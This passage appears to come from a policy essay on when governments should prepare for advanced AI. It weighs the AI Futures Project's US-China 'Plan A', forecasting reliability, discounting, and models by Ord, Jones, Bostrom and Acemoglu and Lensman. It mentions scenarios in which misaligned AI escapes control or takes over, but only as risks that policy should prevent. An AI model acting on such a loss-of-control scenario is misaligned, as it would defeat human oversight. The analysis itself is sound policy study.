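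The scenario's American politics are also open to doubt. A reader of the launch post asked why a government that had decided AI companies were too powerful wouldn't take them over, a possibility missing from the five plans. Another reader, responding to an earlier post by the AI Futures Project, argued that scenarios tend to assume somebody has the authority to pause or inspect AI development when perhaps nobody does. Kokotajlo has conceded a related mistake, that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is easier to achieve than a deal and would make one more likely. He was also encouraged when 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it.

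China's agreement is harder to count on. Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who once worked for the British government, called the plan naive and especially doubted that the Chinese public would be able to see what its regulators were doing. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that China is losing the present race and will come to see how bad that is for it. A deal that lets it draw level should then look attractive. But letting China draw level could make the deal unattractive to America. One critic quoted by Zvi thinks China would accept equality but refuse any deal that kept it behind, and another expects America to insist on staying ahead. If both critics are right, there may be no terms that both countries would accept. After the two presidents met in Washington in September 2026, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts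 saw AI as a risk the countries shared, but thought competition loomed.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped improve the plan, thinks it strengthens a harmful idea by presenting AI as a race with China at all. On this view, nobody wins if the side that finishes first loses control of its own AI. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right, but says the team wanted to start from how policymakers in Washington already think.

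Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, would rather shut development down. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to convince leaders to switch to Plan S. The team objects to starting with Plan S because it thinks the agreement wouldn't last. In the discussion under Zvi's essay, somebody who appears to be on the team put the chance that even Plan A's deal collapses or badly weakens before 2040 at about 50 per cent, and the chance of a secret project matching top experts undetected by then at about 10 per cent. If a deal has an even chance of surviving the eleven years from 2029, then at the same rate of decay it has a one in four chance of surviving 22, which is a good argument against relying on a very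 long shutdown. But the same estimate gives Plan A's own deal an even chance of failing, possibly with far more chips in the world than when it began. Tom Davidson, who developed the takeoff model, compares this stock of chips to dry tinder. The destruction switches are meant to deal with it, but they would have to work when relations between the two countries were at their worst.

Krier would rather societies adapt by trial and error, as they ordinarily do, and take special precautions only against a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He also warns that governments could use systems for monitoring data centres as a tool of repression. The team replies that ten extra years would leave more time for trial and error, and that the American government can already inspect data centres or take control of a company. The first reply is strong if the team is right about how little time there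 is. The second is weaker, because a rarely used power is less dangerous than permanent inspectors and equipment. Publishing what the inspectors see would help guard against repression in a country whose courts and newspapers could act on it.

### Why detail persuades

Krier also complained that a mass of detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had a similar first reaction to Plan A, feeling that too many unlikely things had to go right. The arithmetic supports them. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is

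0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent a step it is still only 35 per cent. Every added detail can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged, yet readers often feel the opposite, because a detailed story is easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger, which psychologists call the *simulation heuristic*.

Expertise doesn't prevent people from judging a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though an invasion followed by a break is only one of the ways relations could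 end.

*AI 2027* aims to follow the likeliest continuation at every point, but a long chain of likely steps is still unlikely to happen in full. For Plan A, the team's own figures are an 18 per cent chance of adoption and a 50 per cent chance of lasting until 2040. Together they give a 9 per cent chance that the plan is adopted and lasts that long, before allowing for secret projects or failed alignment research.

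However, the earlier steps in a good scenario make the later ones more likely. An American president who had staked an election on a deal with China, for example, would be much more likely than most to fund the inspectors. If the first of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance, and each later step has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 50 per cent chance. To refute a scenario, a critic therefore has to say which step doesn't follow from the one before it, not just count the steps.

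### What an unlikely story is good for

A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely to happen exactly as written, because it can expose a problem that would also arise in many other futures. The AI Futures Project, for example, noticed that its treaty needed verification technology. Plans A and S would both require knowing where the world's chips are, and the stricter forms of Plan B probably would too. The case for starting a chip register therefore depends on the combined probability of all the futures in which it would help, which is much higher than 9 per cent. The register has its own costs, and it would be wasted if governments simply raced.

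Military planners accept this more readily than most. Kokotajlo's favourite example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a Japanese war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans had their fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. The game showed that the whole plan depended on surprise, and the planners could have checked that assumption or prepared for it to be false.

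A detailed plan is also easier to criticize, which is useful when the alternatives are vague. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, notes that nobody has publicly worked through the alternatives in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing scenarios. A two-page strategy of beating China to superintelligence also depends on many things going right, including keeping control of the winning system and deciding what to do with a short lead, even though it seems simpler than Plan A. Hobbhahn came to think that he had at first mistaken the difficulty of the problem for a fault in the plan.

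## The case for acting decades ahead

Treaties, inspection bodies and chip registers take years to set up, so a government that wants them ready for advanced AI may have to begin long before it knows when that AI will arrive. Even if the median forecast date is distant, whether to begin now depends on how long the preparation takes, how likely an early arrival is, whether mistakes can be undone, and how bad it would be to act too soon.

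### Lead time and the price of waiting

Suppose a government in 2026 puts the median date for AI that can do all human work at 2050, 24 years away. Suppose also that the chance of arrival is the same in every year until it happens. If h is that yearly chance, then

(1 − h)²⁴ = 0.5

and h is about 2.8 per cent. A licensing agency that takes ten years to build will be ready in time if the AI stays away for ten years, which has a probability of 75 per cent. If the government waits ten years before starting, the AI has to stay away for twenty, and the probability drops to 56 per cent. Waiting adds 19 percentage points to the risk of having no agency, even though both completion dates fall before the median.

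Suppose the agency costs C to build and prevents a loss of 100 if it is ready when the AI arrives. Beginning now is then worth 75 − C on average. Beginning in ten years is worth 56 − 0.75C, because in a quarter of cases the AI arrives before the government has spent anything.

| Cost to build | Net benefit if begun now | Net benefit if begun in ten years | Chance of a useless early design above which waiting wins |
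| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 70 | 52 | 23% |
| 20 | 55 | 41 | 18% |
| 50 | 25 | 19 | 8% |

Beginning now has the higher net benefit in every row, and under these assumptions it always will if the agency is worth building at all. When the yearly chance is constant, a government that waits ten years faces the same decision it faces today, except for a 25 per cent chance that it has already missed its opportunity. A distant date is therefore no reason to wait unless something useful happens in the meantime.

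The most likely benefit of waiting is learning. Officials who design an agency today may guess wrong about how AI will work and build something useless, while another ten years might show them the right design. The last column of the table gives the chance of a useless early design at which acting now and waiting are equally good. For an agency that costs 20, waiting is better if that chance is above 18 per cent, which isn't a high threshold. As Ord notes in his essay for Forethought, nine years ago there were no transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so an agency designed then would have been built for different systems.

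Governments can often begin without committing to a design. Passing an enabling law and training some inspectors now might cut the time needed to build an agency later from ten years to three. An agency begun ten years from now would then be ready in thirteen years, with a 69 per cent chance of being in time. That recovers about two-thirds of the chance that waiting would have lost. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, as this does with the design, *option value*.

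Very short timelines weaken the case for institutions that are slow to set up. If the median were four years away, the ten-year agency would have only an 18 per cent chance of being ready in time, while a measure that takes two years would have a 71 per cent chance. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI comes within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. They take this as a reason to hurry, and it is also a reason to choose quicker measures.

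### What a distant loss counts for today

Economists usually give a later loss less weight than an immediate one. At a yearly discount rate r, a loss of 100 in 24 years counts today as

100 / (1 + r)²⁴

which is 72 at a rate of 1.4 per cent, 49 at 3 per cent and 31 at 5 per cent. No evidence about AI can show which rate is right, because the choice depends partly on how much people ought to care about the future and how rich they expect to become.

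Discounting from the median date alone understates the loss when the discount rate is high. With a constant 2.8 per cent chance of arrival each year, the loss could come soon, in which case discounting would reduce it only slightly. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the loss of 100 counts as about 37 when averaged over every possible arrival year, compared with 31 when discounted from the median date.

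Discounting can determine whether the ten-year agency is worth building. If the government pays up front, an agency begun now is worth building at any cost below 75 without discounting, below about 28 at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and below about 17 at 5 per cent. Both rates are common, and an agency that costs 20 would be worth building at 3 per cent but not at 5. But if the agency is worth building, discounting is no reason to build it later, since waiting delays its benefits too.

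### Early arrival and unequal costs

A measure is worth its cost c if p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that it will be needed and L is the loss it would then prevent. If it costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, any chance above 2 per cent is enough. The early tail of a forecast can therefore matter more than its median. Ord compares a minister who plans only for late AI to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

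A single date leaves out much of Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential term, giving a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later. An administration that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of planning for the wrong one. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is.

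Ord also argues that waiting for the uncertainty to clear is itself risky, because it probably won't clear until AI is already changing the world. By then, governments will have only crude emergency measures left.

Advocates of early action often add that acting too late is a much worse mistake than acting too early, because it may be fatal, while acting too early wastes some money. That is probably true for a modest research budget, but some early measures are expensive. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability law. Early warnings can also reduce trust. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that if a pause came too soon, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that was needed. Advocates therefore have to show that acting too late would be much worse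 for the particular measure they propose, and they also have to defend the probability p.

### When mistakes can't be undone

Waiting is more valuable when mistakes are permanent, but it may be better to delay the technology than the rules. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, one industry at a time, to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries that have switched can't go back. Their example is schools that come to depend on chatbots and only later find that pupils are learning less.

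People in the model learn from the absence of bad news. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is on its way, and λ is the rate at which it would appear, then each year without one lowers μ at a rate of

λμ(1 − μ)

The main numerical example starts with a 20 per cent probability, μ, that the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows.

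In this model, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Adoption is slower in the second case because misuse of a more powerful technology does more damage, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long period of growth that follows. In industries where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

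The 40 years comes from an example and is not an estimate for AI. The new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, and at the slower growth rate it is only about 13 per cent better after 20 years, so industries give up little by waiting. Companies that could already replace much of their costly work with AI would give up far more. In the model, people also learn about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology. If they learn mainly from use, a government that holds back every industry also delays the evidence it is waiting for. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify experiments in a few industries.

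Acemoglu and Lensman's case for regulation depends less on these numbers. Companies bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so without regulation they adopt the technology too quickly, and not always in the right order. A social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that badly damages a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or temporarily barring it from the industries where it could do the most harm. They also note that faster adoption may be better if regulators can prevent misuse. A government that wants AI's benefits soon therefore has a reason to build competent regulators early.

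Regulation can also be hard to undo. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, and that the system for enforcing it could push a society towards totalitarianism. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it carries less of this risk than a new enforcement agency with a large staff and wide powers.

### Which work to do first

Even if it is right to start decades ahead, some kinds of work suit an early start much better than others. The Müller and Bostrom survey, new in 2014, had a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the most-cited researchers. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked what people worried about AI should do with the 25 to 35 years these dates seemed to give them.

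Ord's main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spent the next decade making self-improving AI safer might find that AI wasn't the main danger, that this part of the problem didn't matter, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

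Ord gave four reasons for doing some kinds of work early. Correcting a wrong direction helps more before people have gone far along it. Someone who learns a skill early has longer to use it. An hour spent recruiting might yield a hundred hours of other people's work later. And some research has to happen in sequence, though he was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that the next decade should go mostly to building up people, money and influence, and that more of the direct research should follow. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the danger was real or persuade academics to take it seriously.

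This plan depends on having enough time. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015), then a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, argued that uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for starting direct research straight away. If AI comes early, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work will have mattered more than if it comes late and others have had plenty of time to help.

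Cotton-Barratt compared a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with the same amount aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"). He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the effort, so that going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The ratio of the two values is then

[p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

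where p is the probability of facing that version of the problem, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort it will have received by the time AI arrives. He asked researchers at his institute for estimates, and the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Extra work for the early case was thus about three times as valuable, although the early case was less than a quarter as likely. A second calculation assumed that work on a problem attracts more work, which keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives. There the later case came out ahead, by a factor of about 1.5.

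Only five to eight people gave estimates, and they disagreed widely. The first ratio ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest answer to each question, to about 150, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was worth vastly more than the other, and that people were perhaps neglecting the early case.

Later forecasts have supported his conclusion. The unlikely "soon" period ran to 2035, and by early 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was about 2033. Anyone who had prepared only for the likelier period would now be short of time. But that doesn't show that the particular research people did in 2015 was useful, which was Ord's original worry.

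In 2026, Ord forecast when there would be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more to prepare for early dates. He is less sure that AI safety specialists should, since they may already be betting on an early date rather than just insuring against one.

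Slow projects lose less value to this uncertainty than people tend to expect. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but an option that was ten times better to begin with would still be well ahead. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time. In the other cases, something quicker may be better because AI could arrive before the work has an effect, or because more people will probably work on AI safety later, which makes direct work more valuable now. Ord thinks the second reason is sometimes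 the stronger one.

The 80 per cent figure covers only the risk of being too late. A book could also appear on time but be about the wrong problem. Ord partly allows for this by advising people with slow projects not to tailor them to today's leading companies and politicians, since others may have replaced them by 2035. He also wants people to specialise, with some working as if AI were imminent and others spending a decade rising through a government, so that somebody is ready for each date without having to prepare for all of them.

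### How much to spend

Ord and Cotton-Barratt compare kinds of preparation but do not address how much a whole country should give up for it. The economist Charles Jones takes up that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year of GDP per head. As a precedent, Jones points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

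If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 1 per cent for δ, 180 for V and 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so spending that share of GDP would be justified.

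Jones's full baseline supports far more spending. It assumes a 1 per cent risk in ten years' time, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Without counting future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent.

If the risk is 20 years away instead of ten, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing it falls to 10.2 per cent a year, but the total rises from 1.6 years' GDP in the baseline to about two. Jones's model treats money spent 20 years ahead as no less effective than money spent at the last moment. If Ord was right about nearsightedness, the model overstates how effective early spending is.

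The effectiveness of the spending is the weakest input, because nobody has measured it. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other main inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Eight per cent of US GDP is more than $2 trillion a year, and it is hard to believe that safety researchers could use that much well. A better-supported finding is that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP was worthwhile in about two-thirds of the runs.

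### What delay costs people now alive

Jones's spending model assumes that AI will be developed anyway. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) also asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting for an AI that raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the acceptable risk is 33 per cent. If consumption loses value faster, as seems likely for people who already consume a lot, the acceptable risk falls to 2 per cent or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, it rises to about 25 per cent even with this faster loss of value.

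Bostrom's 2026 paper takes this last thought much further. He considers only people now alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life if the chance of killing everyone, x, satisfies

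(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent.

Waiting can still be right if safety research is making progress. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months. Starting from 50 per cent, it is about nine years. If the risk falls by only a hundredth of its value each year, people should launch at once even at 50 per cent, because waiting gains them so little. In the first two cases, humanity goes ahead with a risk of nearly 19 per cent.

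The short delays depend heavily on m₀, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 per cent, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Using the actual rate lengthens the first delay from eight months to about eleven years. This overcorrects a little, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the case for a very short delay rests largely on assuming that people will die sooner than is realistic.

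Bostrom's choice to leave out future generations matters even more. Counting them would make extinction much worse and make waiting only slightly worse. On the forum page *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered, and offers it as one part of a more complicated ethical view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

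His more detailed models support moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers could make much faster progress on safety once they had the system itself to study. Ord's point about nearsightedness is therefore also a reason to pause after AGI exists rather than before.

Bostrom's argument is about slowing AI down, so it hardly applies to preparation that doesn't slow it. Training inspectors or working out how to verify a treaty costs money but doesn't make anyone wait longer for a cure. Early preparation may even be necessary for the short, late pause he has in mind, because a government that has no means of checking compliance when AGI arrives can't build one in a few months.

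### Two historical cases

The physicist Leó Szilárd is a favourite example of someone who saw a dangerous technology coming and acted in time. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a study by Katja Grace to check this story and see whether it had lessons for AI. Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bomb. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how a patent was supposed to help when patents usually make things more public.

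Szilárd's campaign for secrecy among physicists began in earnest only in early 1939, after German chemists had discovered that uranium atoms could split. He asked colleagues in America and France not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb. The French team published anyway that spring, and American physicists didn't organise voluntary censorship until 1940. Szilárd had foreseen the danger several years earlier, but he could do little about it until other physicists could see it in their own results.

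Szilárd's most effective step sped up the development of the atomic bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* describes how he persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany might be working on a bomb. Einstein's letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. The letter may still have been the right decision given what Szilárd knew, but it shows that an early warning about a dangerous technology can lead a government to race to develop it.

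The 1975 Asilomar conference, which Grace also studied, went more smoothly. Biologists had learned to splice DNA from different organisms only a few years earlier. In 1974 some leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to the experiments that worried them most, and the following February about 140 people met in California to agree on conditions for resuming. They matched the strictness of laboratory precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, when the feared accidents hadn't happened.

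Asilomar supports cautious rules that officials can loosen as they learn, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. It is poor evidence for acting decades ahead, because the scientists were dealing with experiments they could already do, and official rules followed only about two years after the first call for a halt. The scientists were a small group, mostly publicly funded, and the precautions used existing equipment. A treaty on AI chips would need inspectors, monitoring technology and the agreement of rival governments, none of which anyone could arrange that quickly.

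## Objections to basing policy on distant forecasts

Advocates of acting early justify it by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the loss it would cause. Some critics think nobody can estimate the chance, which would make the result worthless. Others accept that forecasts have some value but think governments draw the wrong conclusions from them.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

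Governments usually get probabilities from records of similar past cases or from data combined with tested theory. An insurer uses the first method when it counts past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. Astronomers use the second when they combine counts of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that neither method works for human extinction caused by AI. They say that possible reference classes, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, provide almost no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine, and that no tested theory describes how that would happen.

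That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. After months of debate, the participants gave these chances that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

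The experts' upper figure is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower figure, and few people changed their minds. The written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

The form of the question can make an even bigger difference. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes the institute's survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Experts may be harder to sway, but at least one of those medians is very far from the true probability.

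Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, which would normally help a government decide whom to trust, can't help here. They imagine two forecasters. Forecaster F always gives an event's true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The two forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Although G exaggerates some risks ten-thousandfold, G's average score is barely worse, because only one event in a hundred falls in the range where their forecasts differ, and luck on the other ninety-nine affects the scores far more.

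If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It would then take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to be 95 per cent sure that F scores better. Under the Brier score, it would take on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These numbers depend heavily on how the test is set up. If F and G answered the same questions, their identical scores on ordinary events would cancel out, and by rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough. An examiner could also look only at a forecaster's 1 per cent forecasts. If 1 per cent were right for each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none of them would happen is

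0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a few hundred questions could expose someone who habitually gives one-in-a-million risks a 1 per cent chance. Passing this test on bank failures and volcanic eruptions still wouldn't prove that a forecaster was right about AI, and nobody will ever score a forecast of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts the chance at zero and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster leans towards the top of the plausible range. Some of this lean is justified, because someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01 or 10 per cent should report the average, about 5 per cent. A worse habit is treating ignorance as a reason to avoid low numbers. In titotal's example, an imaginary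 friend who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 per cent chance of a giant eruption within fifty years, when the scientific estimate is about 0.007 per cent.

The argument is also political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a number based on a hunch is not such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such limits would immediately burden companies and researchers who had done nothing wrong, and those people could fairly ask for a better justification than an expert's feeling that the risk is 3 per cent.

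Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who give up numbers will instead use vague words such as "unlikely" or "negligible", which people interpret very differently. Numbers also show when opinion is shifting. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators contradicted each other about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, while the forecast on Metaculus rose from 34 per cent in mid-December to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. People can also misread numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 per cent and considered that low enough to call herself a techno-optimist.

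A more important reply is that uncertainty gives no reason to prefer inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast with no reference class. The AI Futures Project compares their position to the early debate about Covid-19. In March 2020 some people saw the virus spreading exponentially and expected a pandemic. Others thought this forecast relied on too many unproven assumptions, and the delay in responding was harmful. The project also notes that forecasters disagree about the chance of a nuclear war before 2050, with the middle half of Metaculus users giving estimates from 16 to 40 per cent. Few people conclude from this disagreement that governments should ignore the risk.

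Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly against any policy that is worthwhile if the risk is 3 per cent but not if it is 0.38 per cent. They haven't shown that the risk is small, and most of their argument doesn't apply to AI timelines. They accept forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought the milestone meant little, since it required only good marks in graduate exams. They wrote that if they had expected real AGI by then, they would have supported making its safe arrival a global priority. Part of their disagreement with advocates of early action is therefore about when AGI will come, and new evidence can change that.

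### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do so. After somebody invents a better AI method, companies have to build products with it, people have to start using them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage.

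The limits on how fast AI can be developed and adopted are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that can't help a doctor decide whether to prescribe them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, whereas a game-playing program can learn from millions of simulated games in hours. Even where AI is easy to obtain, people may not use it much. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

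If AI's effects take decades to spread, governments can mostly deal with problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on *resilience*, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm. Their examples include early-warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against hackers. They reject *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. They also argue that if everyone depended on a few approved models, a flaw in one would affect thousands of products.

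The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the boldest will determine the pace of change. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. Among legal professionals, one survey found that AI use rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The project is most concerned with AI companies, which can use each new model in their own research as soon as it works. Extremely capable AI might then exist before most offices had trained their staff to use AI.

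The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is spreading slowly through the economy and quickly through AI research. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI is changing the labour market slowly. He cites average economic growth, American unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Productivity gains are also easy to overestimate. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools while believing they were 20 per cent faster, though its early-2025 tools are now obsolete. Meanwhile, METR estimated in November that progress on some kinds of task at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Sarma and colleagues note that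 some people find this combination of slow change in the economy and fast change in AI research especially worrying, because outsiders see little of what happens inside a laboratory until the company releases a product.

Narayanan and Kapoor have left room for this possibility. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. Narayanan still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announces a research organisation that will study the prospects for recursive self-improvement, among other things.

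They also accept that slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, since an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce. Their case against restrictions on misuse is instead that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. On that view, restrictions delay misuse by a few months, which defenders should use to prepare. But a few months could matter a great deal if AI research is accelerating.

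Even if labour policy can wait, the slow diffusion of AI is a weak reason to postpone safeguards at the companies that train the most advanced models. The AI Futures Project already agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on transparency rules, whistleblower protection and accident reporting, and describes them as about 75 per cent allies. The project also argues that preparation would be worthwhile even if the danger were 25 to 100 years away. It says earlier generations could have eased problems such as antibiotic resistance, since doctors overprescribed antibiotics for decades.

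### Do distant risks crowd out present harms?

AI already causes harm through biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A law against deepfakes doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI, and critics worry that legislators preoccupied with AGI will never pass one.

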